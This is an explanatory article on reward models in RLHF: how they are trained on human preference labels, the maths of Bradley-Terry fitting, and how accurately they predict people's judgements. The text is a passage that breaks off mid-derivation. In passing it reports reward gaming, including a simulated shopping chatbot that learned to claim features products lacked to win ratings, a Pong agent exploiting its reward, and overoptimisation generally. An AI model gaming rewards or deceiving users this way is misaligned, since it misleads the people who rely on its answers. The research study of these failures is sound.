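# Reward models as predictors of human judgement: accuracy, range, bias and limits

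## What does it mean to train an AI system on predicted human judgements?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how people would evaluate the output of an AI system. Developers train it on human ratings, comparisons or reactions. They then use its predictions to train a second system, the policy, which learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model that writes the replies. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trying things and receiving scores for them, rather than by copying examples.

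People supply judgements at the start, and perhaps again at intervals. For most of the training in between, nobody looks at the outputs, and the system is trained on the reward model's predictions of how a person would have judged them.

### Why people cannot rate everything

Reinforcement learning needs scores faster than any workforce can supply them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later chatbot training run at Meta, with about 10,000 steps, 128 items per step and four candidate responses per item. If each item is one prompt, that comes to roughly five million responses. The run took one to two days, but one person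 would need some 7,000 hours to score the responses at five seconds each, which is too little time to read most chatbot replies.

A model that predicts human judgements can score outputs fast enough to keep up with training. In *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), which concerns a system that suggests queries to online shoppers, the reward model handled an average of 23.8 requests a second, or about two million a day, with a delay of 1.15 seconds each. It scored outputs while new ones were being generated, so scoring did not hold up training.

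Human labels still take a lot of time to collect. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used thousands of hours of rater time to build a training set of comparisons between summaries. The reward model makes each label more useful by extending the pattern in the labelled examples to outputs that nobody has rated.

### One cycle, followed through a single prompt

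Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen while on lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure. A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The developers generate four replies. The first is a warm, well-organised paragraph that says the two drugs are safe together. The second warns that the combination can strain the kidneys and weaken the blood-pressure drug, and suggests asking a pharmacist. The third gives the same warning but takes a full page, and the fourth digresses into the history of painkillers.

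A rater now ranks the four replies. (A rater is anyone whose rating, comparison, answer or reaction supplies a label. Here the rater is a paid contractor, but in some other systems it is an ordinary user.) Ranking four replies yields six preference pairs, each with two replies to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), raters ranked between four and nine replies per prompt, and nine replies give 36 pairs.

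The developers fit the reward model to such pairs from many thousands of prompts. The model takes a prompt and one response and outputs one number, the score. Fitting adjusts the model until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher score. This uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance a rater prefers one response over the other depends on the gap between their scores.

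The policy then writes replies to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This stage needs prompts but no human labels. Ouyang's team had raters' rankings for about 33,000 prompts and ran the reinforcement learning on another set of about 31,000 without rankings. If raters have tended to favour warm and well-organised replies, the policy's replies will gradually become warmer and better organised on all sorts of questions, including many that no rater has seen.

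Developers usually put a brake on the drift. Stiennon and colleagues give the full reward for a response y to a prompt x as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy in training writes y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting policy would have written it. If training has made a reply ten times as likely, the deduction is β times the natural logarithm of ten, or about 2.3β. Averaged over the replies the policy now writes, the log term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting policy. β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The deduction keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer. It also keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Scores become unreliable for less similar outputs, and a policy optimised too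 strongly against them can gain predicted reward while its real quality falls (overoptimisation).

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use the same scores. Developers draw n responses from the policy and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. They can do this when a user asks a question, which leaves the policy unchanged, or they can train the policy on the responses they keep. Han and colleagues trained the policy on the best of four responses and added a KL penalty.

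The cycle can then start again, with fresh comparisons of the new policy's replies. These can cover behaviour that the policy learned only during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. Nothing in the early comparisons marked such play as bad, presumably because the untrained agent couldn't yet play that way. Language-model work has often followed this cycle less closely than the diagrams show. Most of the comparisons in Ouyang and colleagues came from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

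### Early history, 2017 to 2022

Before 2017, researchers had learned reward functions from human comparisons only on small problems. That year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. Raters watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose between them. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of human time, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the researchers estimated that their method reduced the human interaction needed by roughly a factor of a thousand. The labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, comparable to the $25 cost of computing.

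Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text, training a model to summarize Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the approach from one task to many kinds of instructions with InstructGPT, using about 40 contractors as raters. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. The researchers wrote that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and themselves, and they did not claim to have captured "human values" in any broader sense.

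### Other uses of the same prediction

A model that scores responses is also useful outside the training loop. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, write that developers can use one to filter training data, by discarding examples with low scores, and to choose among several responses when the system answers. InstructGPT's developers also used reward scores to choose which version of their initial, imitation-trained model to keep.

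Companies have also begun to use such models for forecasting. Han and colleagues trained one on the "Love" reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages receive one. They used the model to score candidate chatbots' replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, then compared each chatbot's average score with the rate of Love reactions it later got in live tests. The correlation across ten versions was 0.95. This is a strong result, but ten is a small sample, and none of the versions had been directly optimised for Love reactions.

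In a newer and larger study from the same company, the raw predictions did less well. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, started with a classifier that predicts whether a user will return within six hours. The classifier resembles a reward model, but no policy trains on its scores. The team added a calibration step that converts score differences into expected changes in user engagement over seven days, froze both the classifier and the calibration, and compared the forecasts with 113 later contrasts between a new version and its control. The calibrated forecasts reached an F1 score of 81.1%, a measure that combines the share of predicted changes that were real with the share of real changes that were predicted. The raw classifier scores reached 34.3% and pointed in the wrong direction in 31 cases, while the calibrated forecasts never did. The results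 may differ from the Love result because Han's team predicted a reaction and then counted that same reaction, while Li's team had to predict a week of engagement from a six-hour return. Neither team forecast whether the answers were good, and Li and colleagues still treat live experiments as the evidence for a launch.

Sometimes the same model is used both to train a system and to evaluate it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes production chatbots whose training reward combines a preference model with models of user behaviour. Their developers also use these models' scores to check for improvement before deployment. A rising score is weaker evidence of improvement in this case, because the policy has been trained to raise it.

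### What the score is supposed to predict

"How people would evaluate an output" can mean the rating a person gives now, with the time and knowledge they have, or the rating the same person would give after careful study. The output's real quality is separate from both and does not depend on anyone's rating.

On the ibuprofen question, a hurried rater reads the warm, tidy reply, notices nothing wrong and ranks it first. Given half an hour and a reference book, the same rater would find the interaction between the two drugs and rank the reply last. Even then, the rater could be wrong about what the combination does to a patient's kidneys if the reference book is out of date or the user has left out a relevant illness. Ordinary training labels record the hurried judgement, so a reward model that predicted them perfectly would give the dangerous reply the top score and still count as fully accurate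 by the usual measure.

There is some evidence that readers do miss such errors. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 patient questions from an online health service and asked four physicians to grade the answers; 44% were graded low in accuracy. The 300 lay participants across the experiments rated these low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as answers written by doctors, and said they would tend to follow them. The answers averaged only about 40 words, so their length is unlikely to explain this result. However, the participants were members of the public, not trained raters working from guidelines, and the language model dated from 2024 or earlier. In contrast, participants in *But it sounded confident*, a study of chatbot advice about symptoms, often recognised inaccurate advice,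 though not always, and inaccuracy clearly lowered their trust. Quick and careful ratings probably differ on a substantial minority of answers, and nobody can tell which ones from the quick ratings alone.

Real quality is hard to observe, so researchers mostly rely on experts' careful judgement, as Shekar's team did with its physicians. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, instead built a simulated shop where the facts were known. A shopper with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot for advice and then decides whether to buy. The shopper's utility is −1 for a purchase that fails the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable option. When the chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell below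 zero. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. When raters saw the simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and utility both rose. A language model played both shopper and rater in the main experiments, so the size of the effect in people is less certain, although the researchers report that a study with human participants also favoured training on ratings given after the outcome was shown.

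The instructions given to raters also affect what the reward model learns to predict. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Their reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one they used to judge the result. In an earlier summarisation project, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions, regular feedback and continuous checks of whether raters and researchers agreed. These measures bring raters' quick judgements closer to those the researchers would reach after careful thought.

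### Programs that check, and models that only receive a prompt

Training scores can also come from sources that are not fitted to human labels, such as programs that check whether a reply obeys the instruction "answer without the letter u" or whether the final number in a calculation is right. Malik and colleagues call these programs verifier functions. They do not predict human judgements, so within their scope a hurried reader's mistakes do not affect them. Their scope is narrow. A program could confirm that the ibuprofen reply is under 100 words, but no simple check will establish that its advice is sound.

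Developers can also ask a general-purpose language model which of two replies is better, an approach called "LM-as-a-judge". The model may well agree with people much of the time, but nobody has trained it on a set of human labels for this task, and its answer depends on how the request is worded. Malik and colleagues score both prompted judges and trained reward models on whether they pick the correct response, not on whether they agree with human raters.

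A reward model does not always predict human judgements, because the labels in a preference dataset may come from a program or another language model. A reward model fitted to those labels has the same architecture and kind of output as one fitted to people's choices, but it has learned to predict the labels that the program or other model would give.

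## How is a model that predicts human evaluations built?

Developers build a reward model in roughly the same order whether the labels come from people or another source. They choose prompts and responses, collect labels, combine them into a dataset, and then turn an existing language model into one that outputs a score.

### Choosing what to label

Prompts may come from real users or existing datasets, and responses from one language model or a large pool of them. The selection matters because labels constrain a reward model's predictions only on inputs that resemble the labelled ones. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) proposes finding inputs that the labels don't cover well by fitting several models to the same preference data and searching for new pairs on which their predictions differ most. These pairs are then candidates for human labelling.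 In small experiments with a simulated rater, differences between the models' predictions were an informative sign of error, though all the models can make the same wrong prediction.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the current reward model's mistakes to choose which data to label next. They test the model on human-labelled pairs, then search a pool of public data for similar pairs. They retrieve eight similar pairs for each one the model gets wrong, and one for each it gets right with 90% confidence.

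Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took the labels for their main dataset from votes on online forums instead of commissioning them. They used forum questions as prompts, drew two answers to each with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and treated the answer with the higher net vote as the preferred one. The choice of forum made a large difference. They trained a separate model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and tested it on choices that users of Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, had made between chatbot replies. The StackExchange model predicted 62.8% of these choices, the Quora model 60.2% and the Reddit model 55.1%. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board did as well as the one trained on the whole site, so some of what it learned was evidently not about mathematics.

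### Instructing the raters

To test how much instructions and tools improve labels, Liu and colleagues had the same raters label three similar sets of response pairs under different conditions, then measured how much each set raised a reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points when raters saw only the conversation and the two responses. It rose by 1.1 points when they also saw notes, written by a language model, on the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, and what a good answer would need. It rose by 3.2 points under the full protocol, which required raters to check facts with a search engine and to have a language model run any code. Raters could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves.

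The first gain may be noise, since reward models trained on the three sets before this labelling already differed by up to 0.6 points. The last gain is probably not noise. On the ibuprofen question, the full protocol would have required the rater to look up the interaction between the two drugs.

### The form of the label

Raters can compare two responses without agreeing on what "seven out of ten" means, but the resulting label doesn't show how much better the preferred response is, or whether both are bad. Numerical ratings can record both of these things, and can cover several qualities separately. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset, several trained raters score each response on five dimensions, and their scores are checked for consensus. A yes-or-no reaction, such as a thumbs-up from an ordinary user, takes the least effort and concerns only one response.

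Developers often convert one form of human evaluation into another. Wang, Lin and colleagues turned HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings into preference pairs, as they had done with forum votes. After this conversion, the training procedure treats a small difference in ratings or votes the same as a large one.

When several people label the same pair, developers also have to combine their answers. Suppose three out of four raters prefer the second ibuprofen reply to the third. If developers keep all four labels as separate training examples, the model learns that the preference holds 75% of the time. If they keep only the majority vote, the model learns that the preference is certain. Either way, the model learns to predict the raters' pooled judgements, which across many pairs may not resemble those of any one rater.

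### From a language model to a score

Developers rarely train a reward model from nothing. They start from a base model, a language model that has already learned to process text, and usually one that has also learned to follow instructions. As a language model reads, it converts the text into long lists of numbers called hidden states, and its final layer turns these into the probabilities for the next word. Developers remove this layer and put a much simpler one in its place, which computes

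r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state at the last token of the response, after the model has processed the whole prompt and response. It is a list of numbers, and w is a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the score. The whole network except w starts from the base model, so it keeps the base model's knowledge and some of its preferences.

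### Fitting the Bradley-Terry model

The derivation in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the assumption that each response has a hidden strength p, which is always positive. The probability that a rater prefers response i to response j is i's share of the combined strength:

P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

If one reply has strength 3 and the other strength 1, raters choose the first three times out of four. A neural network more naturally produces scores that can be negative, so one writes p = eʳ, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by eʳ for the first response gives

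P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. A score difference of 1 gives a predicted preference of 73%. A difference of ln 3, or about 1.10, gives 75%, as in the earlier example with strengths 3 and 1.

Fitting makes the observed labels as probable as possible under this formula. For a labelled winner y_w and loser y_l, the loss is

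L = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

With the natural logarithm, the loss is 0.31 when the winner scores 1 higher than the loser, 0.69 when their scores are equal, and 1.31 when the loser scores 1 higher. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

When raters disagree about a pair of replies, widening the gap between the two scores lowers the average loss only up to a point. If 75% of raters prefer one reply, the average loss is lowest, at 0.56, when that reply scores 1.10 higher. At a difference of 3, the average loss rises to 0.80 because the 25% of labels that favor the other reply each add a large loss. But most pairs have only one label, so the model has to infer the 75% from similar pairs in the data.

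Developers can use the Plackett-Luce model instead of splitting longer rankings into pairs. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater first picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses this model, which reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are only two responses.

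### What the scores mean, and what they assume

The training data doesn't fix a zero point for each prompt. If 5 were added to the scores of all four ibuprofen replies, the differences between them would stay the same, and so would the predicted preferences and the loss. A score of 4 on the ibuprofen question and a score of 2 on a request for a poem therefore give no reason to think that the first reply is better.

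Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores is harmless in best-of-n sampling, which compares responses to a single prompt. It is also harmless in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that draws several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. The size of the differences between scores does matter in reinforcement learning. Doubling all the scores has the same effect on the best attainable policy as halving β, the weight on the KL penalty.

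The formula also assumes that all responses to a prompt lie on one scale. If raters prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the two score gaps add up to 2.20, and the model has to predict that they prefer A to C 90% of the time. A single scale cannot represent a cycle, which can arise even when each rater is consistent. Suppose three raters rank three responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are then all equal, so the model predicts 50% for each pair.

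The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that rater noise is consistent across tasks, so a score difference of 1 must mean a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scored reply, whether the task is an arithmetic problem or a sonnet. When raters split evenly, the fitted scores are equal whether the replies are equally good or the raters couldn't see the difference, as may easily happen with drug advice. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a more general probabilistic framework, but only under specific assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

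### Other designs

Developers who have numerical ratings can train a model to predict them directly, a method called regression. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The predictions mean the same thing on every prompt, and each example needs only one response. But raters use scales differently. Liu and colleagues kept to comparisons because they saw no practical way to hold people and language models to the same standard. Minimising squared error also pulls predictions towards the average. If half the raters give a response 1 and half give it 5, the best prediction is 3, a rating nobody gave.

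Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, try to preserve disagreement among human raters. Their training data contain 569,000 samples, each rated on some of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. Their model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a set of ratings. Repeating this many times gives a spread of plausible ratings, and the researchers report that the spread has more separate peaks when human raters disagree more. For ordinary training and testing, though, they average the spread into one number.

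Developers can train a binary classifier on yes-or-no reactions to estimate the chance of a positive reaction, as Meta did with "Love" reactions. This probability means the same thing on every prompt, and users supply the labels through normal use. But a missing reaction might mean that the user disliked the response, was indifferent or never reacts to anything. Classifiers can also learn from preference pairs. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, and that ordinary binary classifiers can be trained to do this. A correct ranking is enough for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the top response, but may not be enough for reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps between scores also has an effect.

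A general pairwise model does not place responses on a single scale. Formenti and colleagues define a preference model as any function that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that the first is preferred. This definition allows cycles and different amounts of noise on different pairs. Because responses have no individual scores, comparing every pair among 16 candidates takes 120 evaluations, while an ordinary reward model needs only 16 to score them all. If the preferences form a cycle, there is also no best response. Some training methods avoid this problem by seeking a policy whose responses no other policy can beat more than half the time. A pairwise model's output may also change when the two responses swap places. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, therefore collect a verdict in each order and discard pairs on which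 the two verdicts conflict.

Generative reward models keep the language model's ability to write, and use it to produce a written assessment followed by a score or verdict. According to *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026), developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, typically GRPO. The model reads a prompt and two responses, writes several critiques that each end in a verdict, and receives a reward for those whose verdict matches the label. Raychev and colleagues compared ways of teaching a 4-billion-parameter model to judge stories after reasoning about them. It matched the labels 60.0% of the time without training, 60.7% after training on its own successful reasoning, 64.7% after learning to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after GRPO.

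Written reasoning lets the model work through a calculation or a piece of code before it decides, and developers can read that reasoning. It also takes far more computing time than producing a single score. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a muddled critique that reaches the right verdict gets the same reward as a sound one. Training on one subject can also reduce accuracy on another. In Su and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematical comparisons from 86.6% to 96.4% but lowered its accuracy on safety comparisons from 71.9% to 68.9%. Scores written as text are also coarse. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate responses from 1 to 10, the models tended to give several candidates the same number.

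Lee and colleagues compared the designs using the same 4-billion-parameter base model and training set. They measured how well each reward model's ranking matched the labelled ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for an identical order and −1 for a reversed one. Averaged over all test items, τ was 0.673 for the ordinary scalar model, 0.588 for the generative model and 0.712 for their own hybrid. The hybrid writes a critique, which a scalar layer reads before assigning scores. Lee and colleagues train the critique writer to make those scores more accurate. The scalar model beat the purely generative one even though the researchers had removed the examples that simple text statistics could predict most easily, which should have favoured the models that reason. The scalar model also beat the hybrid on safety, by 0.929 to 0.850. Raychev and colleagues found instead that models that reason beat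 models that only give verdicts at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. However, they trained the two kinds by different methods, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

### Data quantity, data quality and model size

Wang, Lin and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million StackExchange pairs. On tests with deliberately flawed responses, the loss fell steadily as the data grew. On tests with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion model kept improving with more data, while the 1.5-billion model did not improve on any of them. On tests of subjective preference, more data did not help models of any size. The researchers suspect that forum voters and the people or models that labelled the tests used different criteria, for example for length and formatting. Adjusting for style showed that the 72-billion model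 did better than the 7-billion one, but more training data still did not help, and the researchers leave this as an open question.

The forum data were more useful for training a model before fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons predicted Chatbot Arena choices with 63.3% accuracy, and training it on the forum pairs first raised this to 64.9%. With a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 pairs, the gain was smaller, from 66.2% to 66.8%.

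The evidence on data quality is clearer. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small starting set, while adding curated pairs brought steady gains. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, while filtering by people added 2.3. Language models that were shown similar human-labelled examples did 0.9 points better than those that were not. The team could run this experiment only on the first of eight rounds of curation, so the later rounds may have worked differently.

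In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe POLAR, a method for training reward models in which much of the data requires no judgements of quality. They first give the reward model three outputs for the same prompt, two from one language model and one from another, and train it to give a higher score to the pair from the same language model. They then fine-tune it on human rankings of three outputs. Dou, Liu and colleagues report that performance improved predictably with computing power, and that accuracy on creative-writing preferences rose to 85.5%, from 57.9% for the strongest earlier models. POLAR scores a response by comparing it with a reference answer, which ordinary reward models don't need, so the accuracy comparison probably favours POLAR.

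Malik and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They trained 120 Bradley-Terry reward models, varying the data, the base model, the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data), and scored them on how often they picked the one correct response out of four. The training data was the Tulu preference mixture, with about 270,000 pairs, an earlier Skywork mixture, with 80,000, or both. Training on both gave higher scores than training on either alone for every base model on which they tried all three options. With Qwen 7B Instruct, the average scores were 63.7 for Tulu, 64.5 for Skywork and 73.3 for both. The Tulu data helped more with factual errors, and the Skywork data helped more with safety and with spotting off-topic answers.

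The base model mattered about as much. On the combined data, the reward model built on the raw Llama 8B scored 64.9, and the one built on its instruction-following version scored 72.8. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised this to 76.1. In mathematics, the model built on Qwen 7B Instruct scored higher than both 70-billion-parameter models, which fits with Qwen's strength in the subject. Developers have usually stopped training after one epoch to avoid overfitting, but when the best model was chosen for each of the eighteen combinations of base model and data, eight of those chosen had trained for two. Each of these scores is the best of several runs, so a difference of a point or less is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

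### Labels from people and labels from AI

Much of this data does not record human judgements directly.

| Data | Approximate size | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 pairs | Trained human raters |
| StackExchange pairs for WorldPM | 15 million pairs | Votes by forum users |
| Tulu preference mixture | 270,000 pairs | GPT-4o, a language model |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 training data | 26 million pairs | People for a small part, automatic methods for most |
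| POLAR, first stage | Not comparable | Which language model wrote each output |

Liu and colleagues' first stage used all the pairs that already had human labels and yielded about one million pairs. About 25 million of their 26 million pairs came from the second stage, which involved no human labelling. Human judgement still influenced that stage, because the language models were shown labelled examples and a reward model fitted to human-verified pairs helped to filter the rest. Descriptions of datasets do not always make clear whether people or language models did the labelling. Wang, Lin and colleagues list UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, among their "human preference datasets", while Liu and colleagues cite it as an example of labelling by language models.

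Errors can build up along such a chain. Raychev and colleagues began with Reddit votes on stories and trained a 32-billion-parameter model that agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. That model then labelled the data for the smaller judges, including the one that reached 83.2% agreement with it. The small judge's agreement with the Reddit voters could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%, depending on how often it disagrees with the larger model on pairs that model got wrong. It would be about 69% if the small judge's disagreements with the larger model were unrelated to that model's errors.

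## How accurately can a model predict what people will prefer?

Developers test a reward model by withholding some human labels from training and counting how often the model predicts them. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the labelled winner the higher score. Random guessing scores 50%. In recent tests against human preferences, most reward models have scored between about 55% and 75%. Whether 70% is a good result depends on how consistent the human labels are, which is hard to measure.

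### What developers hold back

The easiest test uses held-out pairs, drawn at random from the same prompts and raters as the training data. When a rater ranks nine replies to one prompt, each reply appears in eight pairs, so a random split puts the same replies in both the training and test sets. The model may then do well partly because it was trained on them. Ouyang and colleagues had a related problem in training. When they shuffled all their pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example.

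Held-out prompts are a harder test because the model has to judge replies to questions it has never seen. Held-out raters show whether the model has learned preferences that raters share or only those of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models predicted the choices of raters whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of held-out raters with 69.6%.

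This small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the raters had in common. But the raters all came from one team of contractors who had passed the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence about people who disagree because their values differ.

Any two of these raters gave the same item the same label 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a familiar rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice would have. Ouyang and colleagues also report 77.3% agreement within a second team, which they hired separately and did not screen. That team was not the held-out group in the accuracy test, so the 77.3% is not comparable with the 69.6%.

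### Calibration

Pairwise accuracy does not depend on the size of the score gap. A Bradley-Terry score gap of 1 implies that people will prefer the higher-scored response about 73% of the time. The model is calibrated if people's actual preferences match its predictions at this gap and at others.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early Anthropic paper, compared reward models' accuracy with the size of the gap between the two responses' scores. Models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident: people preferred the higher-scored response a little more often than the models predicted.

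Developers can use a calibrated model to convert a rise in score into an expected rate of human preference. This works only for people who resemble the raters and for scores within the range the developers checked. Reinforcement learning raises a policy's scores and can push them beyond that range.

### Two reward models on the same human votes

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models on people's choices between chatbot replies on Arena, a comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena. One was Arena's private 32-billion-parameter model, which was trained on over five million human preference pairs. The other was a public 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which was trained mostly on automatically labelled pairs.

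| Type of prompt | Pairs | Arena's private model | Public Skywork model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

With samples this small, sampling error alone could move each figure by roughly 4 to 8 percentage points. Over all 891 pairs, the private model got about 75% right and the public one about 62%, a gap too large to be due to chance. The private model is larger and was trained on far more human labels. It also comes from the company that runs the site, so its training data probably came from similar prompts and voters. The comparison can't show how much each of these advantages contributed to the gap.

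*DualEval* also reports calibration errors of only 1 to 3 percentage points on open-ended prompts. These are errors in its method for ranking chatbots, measured against targets that came from the reward model's scores, so they don't show that either reward model is calibrated to human votes.

### Predicting one verdict and predicting an average

Individual judgements vary a lot by chance, and averaging many of them removes much of that variation, so the same predictor can look much better when tested against averages. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model estimated how safe a street looks to people. Its estimates correlated at about 0.12 with individual ratings and 0.26 with the mean rating of each image.

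The noise ceiling is the best result any predictor could get, given how inconsistent the human labels are. For a correlation, it is the square root of the labels' reliability. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, which gives a ceiling of 0.37. The ceiling for the image means was 0.737. The model reached about a third of the ceiling in both cases, so its correlation with the image means was higher because they are less noisy than single ratings.

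Developers also average over prompts to find out which of two chatbots people prefer overall. Li, Huang and colleagues ranked 18 language models by each reward model's scores and compared the rankings with Arena's public leaderboards, which are based on human votes. The rank correlations for the private model were 0.85 in coding, 0.86 in mathematics and 0.87 in other expert knowledge. These correlations are high for a model that gets around a quarter of individual pairs wrong. Averaging probably also helped Meta's team reach its correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual "Love" reactions across ten chatbot versions.

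Averaging over prompts cancels errors only if they don't all favour the same models. The public model's correlations were 0.51, 0.54 and 0.25. The lowest was for expert knowledge, even though the model had picked the winner in 65.5% of pairs there, more often than in coding. Many of its errors probably favoured some of the 18 models consistently, so using more prompts would not have cancelled them.

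Developers may also want to know what share of people prefer each reply. If 60% of raters prefer one reply, a model that names it the winner is right about the majority but in effect predicts that everyone prefers it. Any model that names one winner has a squared error of at least 0.4², or 0.16, on that pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead has a small group of reward models each pick a winner, and uses the share of models that pick a reply to predict the share of people who prefer it. On every dataset tested, groups of two to four models matched the human splits better than any single model that names one winner could.

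### Is rater agreement the noise ceiling?

Researchers often treat rater agreement as the highest accuracy a model could reach. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this argument about long AI-written research reports in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree and had three of them compare each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs.

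The team then trained a language model to write weighted criteria for each question, which another language model uses to score the reports. On held-out questions, experts preferred the higher-scoring report in 65.7% of pairs. GPT-5, asked directly which report was better, agreed with them 59.9% of the time, and a fixed set of criteria written by people did no better than chance. The researchers call 71.4% a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels, and conclude that ambiguous pairs account for most of the remaining error.

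This doesn't follow from the agreement figure. For a given pair, let q be the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the more popular response, so that q is at least one half. The best possible predictor always picks the more popular response, and matches a single rater with probability q. Two raters agree when both pick the popular response or both pick the other one:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

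Subtracting this from the predictor's accuracy gives

q − q² − (1 − q)² = (1 − q)(2q − 1)

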